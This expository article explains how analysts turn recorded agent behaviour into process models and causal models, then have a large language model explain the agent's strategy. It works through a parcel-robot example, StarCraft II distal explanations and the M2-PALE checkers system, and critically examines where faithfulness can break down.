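# Explaining an agent's strategy from a process model with a large language model

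## What does it mean to explain an agent through a model of its behaviour?

Explaining an agent through a model of its behaviour is a method in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make computer systems' decisions understandable to people. An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. It may play checkers, steer a warehouse robot or place a company's orders. An analyst records what the agent does over many runs, without examining the program's internals, and condenses the recordings into a process model, a graph or net showing which steps may follow which. A large language model then receives the process model and a request to explain in ordinary prose why the agent acts as it does.

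Explaining an agent through a model of its behaviour is attractive because behaviour is easy to record, while the inside of a modern agent is hard to interpret. But the written explanation is several steps removed from the agent, and errors can enter at every step.

### Agents and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes such a problem by a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) that gives a number for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a transition function *p* that gives the probability of each next state. At each step, the agent takes an action, receives the reward and moves to the next state. Its policy π is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy can be deterministic, assigning one action to each state, π(*s*) =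 *a*, or stochastic, assigning a probability to each action in a state, π(*a*|*s*). The goal is a policy that maximises the expected total reward.

A robot might have to fetch a parcel from a locked room. Its state could consist of its position, whether it holds the key and whether the corridor is clear. It can fetch the key, wait, open the door or pick up the parcel. It earns ten points for the parcel and loses one for every step. If there are only a few states, its designer could write the policy as a table with one row per state, and anyone could look up what the robot will do in each one.

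Most interesting agents have too many states for such a table, so designers replace it with a neural network, which computes the choice from the features of the state using thousands or millions of numerical weights. No single weight stands for "the door is locked". Many such networks estimate the action value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. An engineer who inspects the network may therefore find that fetching the key scores 7.2 and waiting scores 6.9, which shows which action has the higher estimated value but not why.

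Other agents have no finished policy and work out each move by search. The best-known method of this kind, Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible futures from the current state. In each round it descends to a promising node, adds a continuation, simulates the rest (often at random) and updates the statistics of every node on the way. When time runs out, it typically takes the action it has visited most. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) explains that these trees are hard to read because they grow unevenly, towards whatever looked promising, and their values are averages over a great many simulated futures. In the paper's test world, a grid of slippery ice with holes in it, one tree recorded 363 visits and an average value of −0.733 for going left, against −0.789 for going down. A person can't tell from these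 numbers what was wrong with going down.

Researchers have long dealt with this kind of opacity by training a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex policy and that people can inspect. Saulières counts 34 works that do so, of which 17 use decision trees and nine use graphs. In one of these graphs, by Topin and Veloso, each node groups similar states and shows the action the agent takes there, and each arrow shows the probability of moving to the next group. A process model is similar to these graphs, but its nodes are steps instead of states. It therefore shows what the agent had done before it acted, but not what situation it was in, unless the analyst included something about the situation in the step's name.

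### From ten runs to a graph

The techniques for building process models come from process mining, a discipline that grew up around business records such as purchase orders and invoices. Its raw material is the trace, the ordered list of steps recorded in one run. A collection of traces, with each step labelled as an event, makes an event log. Suppose the parcel robot has completed ten runs:

- six of (key, door, parcel)
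- two of (wait, key, door, parcel)
- two of (key, wait, door, parcel)

There are 34 events in all. In the four runs with a wait, the robot finished with one point less, and an onlooker would want to know why.

Process discovery means building a process model automatically from such a log. The simplest kind of model is a directly-follows graph, which has a node for each activity, plus a start and an end, and an arrow wherever one activity immediately followed another. The algorithm only has to count how often each of these steps occurred and label the arrow with the total. The robot went straight from key to door in the six short runs and in the two that began with a wait, so the arrow between them is labelled 8.

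| From | To | Count |
|---|---|---|
| start | key | 8 |
| start | wait | 2 |
| key | door | 8 |
| key | wait | 2 |
| wait | key | 2 |
| wait | door | 2 |
| door | parcel | 10 |
| parcel | end | 10 |

Each arrow in the graph matches a pair of neighbouring steps in the log, but following the arrows can produce a run that never happened. For example, the path from start to wait, then to door, then to parcel describes a robot that goes through a locked door without fetching the key. The arrow from start to wait comes from runs in which the robot did not have the key yet, while the arrow from wait to door comes from runs in which it did. The graph stores only pairs of neighbouring steps, so it does not record this difference. It also contains a loop between key and wait, so it allows a run in which the robot fetches the key five times.

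More data would not fix this. Van der Aalst (2019), in *A practitioner's guide to process mining*, simulated 10,000 cases of an office process with seven activities, some of which could happen in any order. The resulting graph was almost fully connected. It contained a loop between paying and confirming a request, although no case included either step twice.

### The same runs as a Petri net

A Petri net can express what the graph cannot. It consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which represent steps. A transition can fire only if each of its input places holds a token. When it fires, it removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. The following net fits the parcel robot. It starts with one token in "key wanted" and one in "pause possible".

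| Step | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| key | key wanted | key in hand |
| wait | pause possible | pause over |
| (skip, leaves no event) | pause possible | pause over |
| door | key in hand *and* pause over | door open |
| parcel | door open | finished |

If the robot waits first, the token in "pause possible" moves to "pause over", and the other token stays in "key wanted". The door cannot open yet because "key in hand" is empty. Once the robot fetches the key, both inputs of the door transition hold a token. The door then opens, which merges the two tokens into one, and the parcel step moves that token to "finished". The silent skip allows for the six runs without a wait. Trying every order shows that the net permits exactly the three recorded sequences. Fitness measures how much of the log a process model can reproduce, and precision measures how much unrecorded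 behaviour it excludes. On this log, the graph and the net differ only in precision.

The table makes the net look easier to interpret than what a discovery algorithm returns, which has places with labels like p1 and p2. A person who knows what keys are for added the description "key in hand". A language model that receives only the net has to supply such descriptions itself.

### Why anyone wants prose

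Even an exact Petri net has to be put into words, because few of the people who need an explanation can read one. Lu and colleagues have in mind users such as transport operators, who know the decisions thoroughly but don't know the search algorithm. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why organisations need explanations when they let agents carry out parts of their business. Staff hesitate to rely on recommendations whose grounds they cannot see. When an agent fails, somebody has to assign responsibility and correct the fault. Unfair decisions have to be detected, and in fields such as finance and health care the organisation must be able to show that it follows the law. For these purposes, the paper calls for explanations that people can interpret and that reflect how one action depends on another.

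Long before large language models existed, programs could write sentences by filling in templates. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that does this to display its reasons during play. Its makers found the template sentences repetitive and too technical, and began passing them through a language model. Templates also take a lot of work. Earlier explainers of tree search needed an expert to write question types, logical formulas and variables for each new task, and Lu and colleagues set out to remove this work. A language model accepts nearly any structured input and nearly any question, and it returns fluent paragraphs whether or not the input contains the answer.

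### From agent to reader

The chain of explanation runs from agent to log to process model to text to reader. Van Oerle, Bemthuis and Bukhsh (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction*, write the steps from log to text as two functions. In slightly simplified notation, a discovery algorithm turns the log *L* into a process model, *M* = Discover(*L*), and a language model turns that model into an explanation, *E* = LLM(*M*). Together, these give *E* = LLM(Discover(*L*)). The agent does not appear in this formula, so anything the log omits can reach the text only as a guess from the language model's general knowledge of robots and doors.

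The information lost between the agent and the log depends on what the analyst chooses to record. Suppose the parcel robot waits whenever somebody stands in the corridor. If the log records "wait" but not that the corridor was occupied, the reason for waiting is lost before any process model is built. Real logs involve the same kind of choice. In *M2-PALE*, Qian, Zhao and Miller (2026) recorded the piece, the direction of the move and the reward for their checkers player, but left out the exact squares.

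The step from log to process model can add behaviour, as the keyless robot shows, and it can also hide some. If an analyst deletes the "wait" node from the finished graph, the arrow from key to door is still labelled 8, so the robot appears to have gone on to the door after fetching the key in only eight runs out of ten. Deleting the waits from the log and recounting gives the correct figure, 10. According to van der Aalst, most commercial tools simply remove nodes from the finished graph. In his example, activity *a* always leads to activity *c*, after six days on average, but the resulting graph shows it doing so only half the time, after ten days. Van Oerle and colleagues also warn that the widely used Inductive Miner algorithm may return Petri nets that permit more behaviour than the log contains.

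The language model can misreport the process model it is explaining. Lu and colleagues give an example in which the language model read a search tree instead of a process model, but the task is similar. Asked why the agent on the ice went left, it replied that going down had been rejected for its high risk rate of 34.1%. A few lines later, it put the risk of going down at 78.4% and that of going left at 58.4%. If the first figure were right, going down would have been safer than going left, and the agent would have rejected the safer action for being too dangerous. The language model can also misread the question, and a sound answer about the wrong action is of little use. In Lu and colleagues' test, it correctly identified the action the user was asking about in 15 of 21 questions.

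The last link, from text to reader, can fail even if the others hold. Van Oerle and colleagues cite a study by Kubrak and colleagues of explanations in process monitoring. Dialogue with a language model helped people understand, but it often didn't answer "why" and did little to help them judge how far to trust the system. Readers may also believe an explanation too readily. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two recent studies in which people often found a language model's defence of its own answer persuasive although the answer was wrong. Those models were explaining themselves, but readers would probably be no harder to persuade if the explanation were about a robot they could not question.

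The links are separate, so each needs its own evidence. The language model can misread a net that reproduces all ten runs, and the robot may have waited for a different reason even if the text matches the net line by line.

### Faithful to what?

A truthful explanation is usually called "faithful". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind an output, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it in much the same way. Both definitions concern language models that explain themselves. Here, the language model explains a separate agent from a process model, so "faithful" is ambiguous. An explanation can be faithful to the process model, if it agrees with the graph or net that the language model received, or to the agent, if it agrees with how the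 agent actually chooses.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness to the input from faithfulness to the language model's inner decision process, and says that researchers confuse the two. Faithfulness to the process model is the first kind. Faithfulness to the agent resembles the second, except that the decision process belongs to the agent rather than to the language model that writes the explanation.

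The parcel robot shows that an explanation can be faithful to a process model without being true of the agent. "The robot can wait and then open the door without fetching the key" is faithful to the directly-follows graph but false of the robot. "The robot waited because somebody was in the corridor" is, on the supposition above, true of the robot, but nothing in the graph or the net supports it. It is therefore a hallucination, a statement by a language model that its input does not support, even though it happens to be true. "The robot waited to let its battery cool" also has no support in the process model and, on the same supposition, is false of the robot. To a reader who has only the text, it sounds as plausible as the explanation about the corridor.

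An explanation's plausibility is how good it sounds, whether or not it is true. Each of the three properties needs its own test. Anyone who has the graph can check a text against it. Asking readers whether a text convinces them measures plausibility, but a high score doesn't show that the text is faithful to the graph or to the agent. Faithfulness to the agent is the hardest to establish, because nobody can directly observe a network making a decision. Researchers who study language models' explanations of themselves have the same problem and rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next.

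## What makes an explanation causal, and what makes it distal?

"The robot waited because somebody was in the corridor" explains the wait by something that came before it and caused it. "The robot waited to let its battery cool" explains it by a purpose that had not yet been achieved when the robot stopped. A program needs information about what the action depended on to produce the first explanation. To produce the second, it needs information about what the action leads to and some reason to think that the agent acted for the sake of that result.

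*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, describes this old ambiguity using Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are spherical because of physics, not for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are spherical because a designer wanted them to roll. An agent trained by reward doesn't fit neatly into either category and falls somewhere between them.

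### Causes in chains

Most accounts of causation compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In the classical version, an event C caused an event E if E would not have occurred without C. A statement of this kind, about a case that never arose, is a counterfactual. Causes also form chains, and Miller sets out five types that the psychologist Denis Hilton and his colleagues distinguished:

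| Type of chain | How the events relate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfolding | Each event brings on the next | Flipping a switch sends current to a lamp, which lights up |
| Opportunity | The earlier event makes the later one possible | Installing the switch lets somebody flip it, which lights the lamp |
| Temporal | The result needs both events, in either order | Two people win if both their coins land heads |
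| Coincidental | One event leads to the other this time, but not as a rule | A cigarette starts a house fire |
| Pre-emptive | One event forestalls another that would have had the same result | A woman unlocks the car by key just before her husband presses the remote |

The counterfactual test alone doesn't distinguish an unfolding chain from an opportunity chain, because the lamp stays dark if the switch isn't flipped or was never installed. The chains differ in how likely the earlier event makes the later one. Flipping the switch almost guarantees the current, whereas an installed switch may go unused for years. Similarly, fetching the key lets the parcel robot open the door but does not make it do so. The Petri net for the robot contains this relation, because the door step needs a token that only the key step supplies. The directly-follows graph shows only that the door step often came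 straight after the key step.

People explain an outcome by selecting from the chain of causes behind it. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, found that people tend to pick the most recent cause when the chain consists of physical events, but trace the outcome back to an earlier cause when that cause is a human action. The experiments used unfolding chains, so they don't show how people treat opportunities. The finding about human actions also may not apply to a computer program.

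However, people do seem to treat some programs as if they were. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked 54 people to explain what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenarios, and had 382 others rate the explanations. The first group mentioned mental states as readily for self-driving cars as for human drivers. The raters preferred teleological explanations, which refer to a purpose, to counterfactual ones, and they rated an explanation higher the more teleological it seemed. This fits Böhm and Pfister's theory in *How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) that people ordinarily explain actions by goals, and goals by higher goals or by temporary states such as emotions.

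Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactuals. In one by Celar and Byrne, an algorithm judged whether somebody was over the drink-driving limit. People were more satisfied when told that three units would have kept the person under the limit than when told that five units had put the person over it. Gyevnar and colleagues note that such algorithms apply very simple rules, whereas people tend to see a car in traffic as an agent with aims. They also asked only for counterfactuals that change the circumstances, such as "if nobody had been crossing, the car would not have stopped". A counterfactual that changes the action, such as "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians", comes much closer to stating a purpose. Their result is therefore weaker evidence against counterfactuals in general than it first appears.

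### One word, two directions

In psychology, a distal cause is further back in time than the proximal cause, which is next to the outcome. In the lamp example, installing the switch is the distal event. In *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues (2020) start from the same opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C, but they call B "distal".

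This is because Madumal and colleagues are explaining a different event. Suppose the robot fetches the key, opens the door and gets the parcel. A psychologist explaining why the robot has the parcel looks back and finds a distal cause in fetching the key. Madumal and colleagues explain why the robot is fetching the key, so they look forward to opening the door, which the robot has not done yet. They define the distal action as the one that "depends the most on the execution of the current action". Their examples come from the strategy game StarCraft II, where a player must build barracks before training marines, so training marines is a distal action for a player who is building barracks.

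The term has since become looser. In M2-PALE, Qian and colleagues use it for answers about what strategy to follow in possible future situations. Such an answer may describe a plan without naming any action that the present move makes possible. An advantage of the narrower sense is that anyone who knows the rules of the game can check whether the first action enables the second.

Future actions cannot cause present ones, so "it trained a marine to enable an attack" explains the agent's choice causally only if something related to attacking already influenced the agent when it chose. This could be true of an agent that plans by tree search, since the attack may appear among the futures it simulated. But Madumal and colleagues explain model-free agents, which learn from rewards which actions work well in which states and have no model of the game for simulating consequences. For these agents,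 the sentence can mean at most that training marines came to score well because attacks tended to follow and bring rewards. Showing this would require evidence about how the agent learned.

People also use this forward-looking kind of explanation when they explain agents in their own words. Madumal and colleagues showed 30 people agents playing StarCraft II. Some participants saw only a description of the behaviour, some also received explanations linking states to actions, and some received causal explanations. Each then watched new behaviour and wrote their own explanations in eight rounds, which produced 240 texts. The researchers sorted the contents into nine codes, of which the most frequent were the agent's actions and the features of the situation. The third most frequent was "temporal", meaning a reference to something the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the AI would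 want to "have barracks so that it can then train soldiers". Even some participants who had received no explanations used causal language.

These results show that people readily mention future actions, which the paper takes as confirmation that they use opportunity chains. But earlier actions don't always enable the future actions people mention. A statement such as "It will build barracks and then attack" might be coded as temporal even though it doesn't claim that the barracks make the attack possible. The barracks quotation is a true opportunity chain, but how many of the other temporal references are can't be determined from the count.

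### A causal model with actions in it

To generate causal explanations automatically, a program needs the causes in a form it can compute with. The usual choice is a structural causal model, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed. It has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that calculates its value from other variables. For a lamp the equation might be *lit* = *wired* and *flipped*. A set of facts is then an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

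- the facts and the event both hold in the actual situation
- with other values for those facts, the event would not have occurred
- the set contains nothing superfluous

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, added actions to this scheme and called the result an action influence model. Each arrow in its graph carries the name of an action, and the equation behind the arrow applies only when the agent takes that action. Their StarCraft II graph has four actions (build a supply depot, build barracks, train a marine, attack) and nine variables:

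- the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks
- the location of the enemy
- the number, health and location of the agent's own units
- the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed

If the agent trains a marine, for instance, its number of units *A*ₙ depends on its supply depots *S* and barracks *B*, which gives the equation *A*ₙ = *F*(*S*, *B*). The two counts of destroyed enemies represent the reward and have no outgoing arrows.

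*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes this another way, as a set of ordinary structural causal models, one for each action. Writing an equation for every pair of action and variable would take 4 × 9 = 36 equations in the StarCraft case. Madumal and colleagues need fewer because they write one only where an action influences a variable.

Answering a why question then means following the arrows from the action. For "build a supply depot", the path runs from supply depots to the agent's units and on to destroyed units and buildings. A complete explanation lists every variable on the path with its current value. Because a long path would overwhelm the reader, Madumal and colleagues define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only the variable that the action changes first, the variables just before the reward, and the reward. They keep the end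 of the path because McClure and Hilton had found that people care most about the goal when somebody explains an action. The supply depot's path is so short that its minimal explanation includes every variable.

A contrastive explanation answers a why-not question by giving the reason the agent did one thing rather than another. The method works out one path for the action taken and one for the alternative, fills in the values and reports the differences. In the printed example, the agent has one supply depot, two barracks and 22 units, and the question is why it is building a depot and not barracks. The counterfactual has three depots and is otherwise the same. The explanation given is that a depot is more desirable because it means more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. It omits the depot counts, one and three, which are the only difference the method found.

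It is also unclear where the three comes from. By the definition, only variables further along the path from the alternative action should change, and supply depots do not lie on the path from barracks. The three presumably comes from the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

While the agent learns, the program stores each state, action, reward and next state, then uses this data to fit a regression equation for the variables that each action influences. The team tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. The program compared each variable's predicted value with its actual value and chose the action associated with the variable that had the largest gap, assuming the agent would try to correct whatever was furthest from where it should be. Across six environments, the predictions were right between 56% and 95% of the time, depending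 on the environment and the type of regression.

That assumption about gaps had to substitute for the agent's policy, which the equations do not contain. In their later work on distal explanations, Madumal and colleagues point out that structural equations model the environment, so they can show why an action is good but not why the agent chose it. An agent that built supply depots at random would still have more depots afterwards, and more depots would still support more marines, so the action influence model would explain a random choice the same way as a deliberate one.

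### Building the distal explanation

The distal explanation model keeps the causal graph and adds a decision tree as a surrogate for the policy. The program trains the tree on recorded pairs of states and actions until it imitates the agent. A full-grown tree would give far too many conditions to read, so Madumal and colleagues limit it to as many leaves as there are actions, which is four in StarCraft II. Each action then has a single path, and so only one set of conditions that can explain it.

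Suppose the agent builds a supply depot. The tree's path to that action has two conditions: the agent has at most five units (*A*ₙ ≤ 5) and more than two barracks (*B* > 2). The variables in these conditions are the decision nodes. Write *X*_d for the set of decision nodes and *X*_a for the set of intermediate variables on the action's causal path. The explanation for a why question is then the pair

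(*R* = *r*, *X*ₙ = *x*ₙ), where *X*ₙ = *X*_a ∩ *X*_d.

*R* stands for the reward variables at the end of the path, and the small letters stand for current values. The intersection keeps variables that both matter to the tree and lie on the path from the action to the reward. For the depot, that leaves the number of units. (The paper's own example also names barracks as the common node at one point, although barracks are not on this path.)

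The intersection removes the condition on barracks, even though that condition made the tree choose a depot. With two barracks or fewer, the tree would have chosen to build barracks. A variable can therefore determine the surrogate's choice and still be missing from the explanation, because the graph does not place it downstream of the action.

For a why-not question the program looks for a small change that would have led the tree to choose the alternative. It takes the conditions on the path in turn, starting with the one nearest the leaf, and moves the value just past the boundary. If the agent has three barracks and the boundary is two, it tries 1.99, a number of barracks that no player has ever owned but that lands on the other side of the split. The tree now picks "build barracks". With *X*_c for the decision nodes found in this way and *X*_b for the intermediate variables on the alternative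 action's path, the explanation is

(*R* = *r*, *X*_con = *x*_con), where *X*_con = *X*_b ∩ *X*_c,

and the text contrasts the actual values with the altered ones. Units and barracks both belong to this intersection, but the example reports only barracks, whose value changed. In ordinary words, the agent isn't building barracks because it already has three, and it would build them if it had fewer than two. (The tree's own boundary implies that exactly two would do.)

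The distal part is a third element:

(*R* = *r*, *X*_con = *x*_con, *a*_d), where *a*_d ∈ *A* ∩ *A*_c.

Here *a*_d is the predicted distal action, *A* is the set of all the agent's actions, and *A*_c is the set of actions on the causal path of the current action. The prediction comes from a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and here has a hidden layer of ten units. It takes the preceding states and actions as input and predicts a future action and the expected reward. If that action is on the causal path, the program adds it to the explanation.

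The network is trained to predict the next action on the causal path. A distal action is defined as the one that depends most on the present action, which need not be the next one. In StarCraft II the two are usually the same, because the rules force players to build things in a certain order. Where steps can come in any order, a network trained this way could easily mistake a habit for a dependence. Whether records of behaviour can reveal dependence at all is a harder problem.

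### "Train marine to enable attack"

Madumal and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with the question of why an agent is training a marine rather than building barracks. The tree gives the number of units as the relevant variable, with an actual value of 10 and a counterfactual value of 5. The network predicts "attack", which passes the test because it is on the causal path from training marines to destroyed enemies. A template then produces the explanation, which, slightly tidied, is that the number of units is below the optimal 18, so training a marine is more desirable, to enable an attack, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The older causal explanation of the same choice includes having more units and the same goal, but no attack.

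The distal version is clearly more informative. A reader learns what the marines are for. But the sentence looks more unified than it is, because its parts come from different places:

| Part of the sentence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| the number of units matters | the decision tree that imitates the agent |
| "to enable the action attack" | the recurrent network, filtered by the causal graph |
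| the goal of destroying units and buildings | the end points of the causal graph |
| "more desirable" | the template |

Only the first part describes how this particular agent chooses, and it does so through an imitation of the agent. The network was also trained on the agent's behaviour, but in this example the graph nearly determines the answer before the network runs, because the path from training a marine to the reward involves only training and attacking. None of the three definitions compares how desirable the two actions are, so they don't support the phrase "more desirable".

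The numbers don't match either. The counterfactual was 5, so the tree's decision depended on the agent having more than five units, but the sentence gives the reason as having fewer than 18. Both statements could be true if 18 is another boundary in the tree, perhaps the point at which the agent stops training and attacks. In that case, having fewer than 18 units would explain why the agent isn't attacking yet, which wasn't the question. The agent isn't building barracks because it has more than five units.

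### How closely the tree follows the agent

Madumal and colleagues tested the decision tree by having it predict the agent's next action in six environments. Five are standard test problems in reinforcement learning, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart or landing a spacecraft, and the sixth is the StarCraft II scenario. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. For the structural equations, it uses the best of the three regression methods.

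| Environment | Structural equations | Tree with limited leaves | Unlimited tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| MountainCar | 69.7 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Taxi | 74.2 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| LunarLander | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 97.4 | 86.0 |

The limited tree is more accurate than the equations in every environment, though by less than a point in LunarLander. It is at worst slightly less accurate than the unlimited tree, and in StarCraft II it is much more accurate, probably because the unlimited tree overfits its training data. Explanations can therefore use a short list of conditions, which is easier to read, with almost no loss of accuracy.

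The scores range from about 68% to 97%. The lowest is for BipedalWalker, where a simulated robot learns to walk and the tree disagrees with the agent at nearly one step in three. At those steps, the conditions on the tree's path can hardly be the agent's reasons, since they lead to a different action. Even in StarCraft II, the tree can predict the agent's action without capturing its reasons. If the agent always has many barracks when it has many workers, a tree that tests the number of barracks will predict the choices of a network that responds to the number of workers. The scores also don't measure how often the recurrent network identifies the right distal action, which is the new part of the explanation. A separate experiment with 90 people tested whether the explanations help readers.

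None of these scores tests the causal graph, because people drew it. The action influence model learns the strength of each influence from data, but somebody must first specify which variables influence which. For the distal model, Madumal and colleagues again made the graphs by hand, for the StarCraft scenarios and for the five standard problems. They consider such graphs easy to check against data but concede that drawing them may become infeasible in larger domains. If whoever drew the StarCraft graph had forgotten that marines require barracks, no explanation could present barracks as a step towards an attack, however heavily the agent relied on them, and readers would see no sign of the omission.

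The template, by contrast, is rigid and its sentences are clumsy, but it cannot add a variable, action or goal that the program did not supply. M2-PALE replaces the handmade graph with a discovered process model and the handmade template with a language model.

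## How did one system turn a checkers player's moves into a strategic explanation?

M2-PALE is short for "MCTS-Minimax Process-Aided Linguistic Explanations", where MCTS is Monte Carlo tree search. Qian and colleagues wrote a checkers program, had it play both sides, and ran discovery algorithms on the recorded moves. They then gave the resulting nets to GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to explain each side's strategy. Their paper includes the prompt, the contents of two small nets and the text GPT-5 wrote about them, so a reader can trace its sentences back to the moves they describe.

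### The player

A tree search concentrates on lines of play that look promising, so it can overlook a single strong reply. If a move works well against nine of the opponent's ten replies but loses by force against the tenth, its average result over all the simulations looks good until the search has tried the tenth reply often enough. Baier and Winands, in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids*, describe such traps as one reason tree search did worse in chess and checkers than an older method, minimax search. Minimax examines every move down to a fixed depth and assumes that both sides play their best. It gives a position the value of its best successor if it is the player's turn, and of its worst successor if it is the opponent's.

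Baier and Winands combined the two methods in three ways, and M2-PALE uses the one that runs minimax within the simulated games. Before each simulated move, a minimax search looks a few moves ahead. The simulation plays a forced win if the search finds one and avoids any move found to lose by force. Otherwise it chooses a move at random, as in the plain method. The simulated games contain fewer blunders as a result, so their outcomes better indicate how good a position is.

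Qian and colleagues changed this method somewhat. Baier and Winands play every simulated game to its end and use no knowledge of the game beyond who has won. The M2-PALE player stops its simulations at a depth of 10, 20 or 30, and its minimax search scores unfinished positions with a heuristic, a rule of thumb for how good a position is. The paper doesn't give the heuristic. The public program they built on, *Python Checkers AI* by techwithtim, scores a position by the difference in pieces, plus half a point for each extra king, but they may have replaced this. When a heuristic is available, simulations may not be the best place to use minimax. In the three games tested in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations (Extended Abstract)*, the strongest hybrid used minimax to influence which moves the tree tries first.

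Whichever heuristic it uses, the player chooses a move by comparing thousands of simulated continuations, not just by counting the points the move wins immediately. A true explanation of the choice would therefore have to refer to how those continuations turned out.

### The game and its log

The board has the usual 64 squares, but each side has three pieces instead of 12. A player earns seven points for capturing a piece and seven for getting a piece to the far row, where it becomes a king. Qian and colleagues ran nine tests of 100 games each. They varied the number of search rounds per move (1,000 to 3,000), the depth of the simulations and the depth of the minimax search (1 to 3). Three of the tests used the maximum for all three settings, so the nine tests covered only seven combinations. The explanations come from games with the maximum settings, which averaged roughly 80 to 100 moves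 per side.

Red's moves go into one log and White's into another, with one trace per game and one event per turn. Each event's label gives the piece the opponent last moved and its direction, the piece the player moved in reply and its direction, and the points the player earned. In one event from the paper's sample log, White moved its piece 3 right and up, and Red answered by moving its piece 2 left and up, earning no points.

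The opponent's last move is all the label contains about the situation in which the player chose. Three pieces and four directions make 12 possible last moves, or 13 with the opening, when there is none. The six pieces can stand on the 32 playing squares in

32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 ≈ 650 million

ways, even if play can't reach all of them. Two events with the same last move can therefore come from entirely different positions, and nothing in the log would show it.

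A reader who pictures an ordinary board will also misread the directions in a move such as "left, up", because "left" is apparently Red's forward direction and "up" and "down" are sideways. In the two sample games printed in the paper, Red's pieces move only left and White's only right, until a red piece that has just earned 14 points turns back to the right. Fourteen points are consistent with a capture and a crown in a single move, and a king may move backwards. In techwithtim's program, too, Red's ordinary pieces can only move towards lower row numbers and White's towards higher ones.

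A label with seven points is also ambiguous, since it could mean either a capture or a crown. In techwithtim's program, the count of kings goes up whenever a piece lands on an end row, even if it is already a king. If M2-PALE's player earns its points from the same event, a king could repeatedly collect seven points by stepping off the row and back. It is unclear from the paper whether this is possible.

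### Three ways to build the net

Qian and colleagues used the process-mining toolkit ProM to run three discovery algorithms on each log. The parcel robot's ten runs show how the algorithms differ.

The Alpha Miner uses only which steps ever directly followed each other. If step B directly followed step A but A never directly followed B, it puts a place between them, so that A has to come before B. If both orders occurred, it treats the two steps as independent. In the robot's log, key and wait occurred in both orders and each sometimes came directly before door, so the net requires both before door. The Alpha Miner cannot make a step optional. Even if an analyst adds an artificial start step to every run, its net still requires the robot to wait each time, which excludes the six runs without a wait.

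The second algorithm, iDHM, is a heuristics miner, a type of algorithm that uses how often one step follows another and can leave out rare sequences. Qian and colleagues expand the abbreviation as "Interactive Discovery of Hybrid Models", but the name belongs to the interactive, data-aware heuristics miner of *Heuristic mining revamped* (2017). The data-aware part addresses a drawback of leaving out rare sequences. In *Data-driven Process Discovery*, Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues point out that rare behaviour isn't always noise and may reveal something important about a process. For example, if a player sacrifices a piece only in certain positions, an account of its strategy should mention the sacrifice. The miner can find such conditions only if they are recorded as separate data, but M2-PALE's printed logs put the opponent's move and the points in the name of the step.

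iDHM produces a causal net, where "causal" means only that some steps regularly depend on others in the recorded order. ProM cannot measure how well such a net fits a log, so Qian and colleagues could score only the other two algorithms.

The Inductive Miner works from the top down. It tries to split the steps into groups that follow one another, exclude one another, run side by side or form a loop, and then splits each group the same way until only single steps remain. For the robot, it first puts key and wait before door, and door before parcel. It then finds that key and wait can come in either order, and it makes wait optional because some runs skip it. This yields the Petri net described earlier. When no split fits, the algorithm falls back on a net that allows the steps in almost any order. Either way, the net is sound, meaning a run can always reach the end and leaves no stray tokens.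 Qian and colleagues based the explanations on the Inductive Miner's nets because these could replay every recorded game.

### The prompt

The prompt gives GPT-5 the role of an expert in process mining and explainable AI, includes a space for the net, and sets three tasks. Qian and colleagues call the first two causal and the third distal.

| Question | What GPT-5 has to identify |
|---|---|
| Why this action? | Patterns in the net that justify this step over others |
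| Why not that alternative? | Bottlenecks, deadlocks or poor end states on the rejected path |
| What strategy next? | Long-term objectives, predicted from the loops and paths in the net |

The net lacks much of the information these tasks need. The prompt tells GPT-5 to base its answers on "transition probabilities", but a plain Petri net has none, so someone would have to calculate them from counts in the log. The net is even less useful for the why-not task, which involves deadlocks, bottlenecks and poor end states. A deadlock is a state from which a run can't continue, and a sound net has none. A bottleneck is a step where runs lose time, and the printed logs contain no times. Qian and colleagues describe the nets as converging on a single end, so there is no better end state to compare it with. If GPT-5 kept to the net, it would have to answer that the net doesn't show why the player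 dismissed anything.

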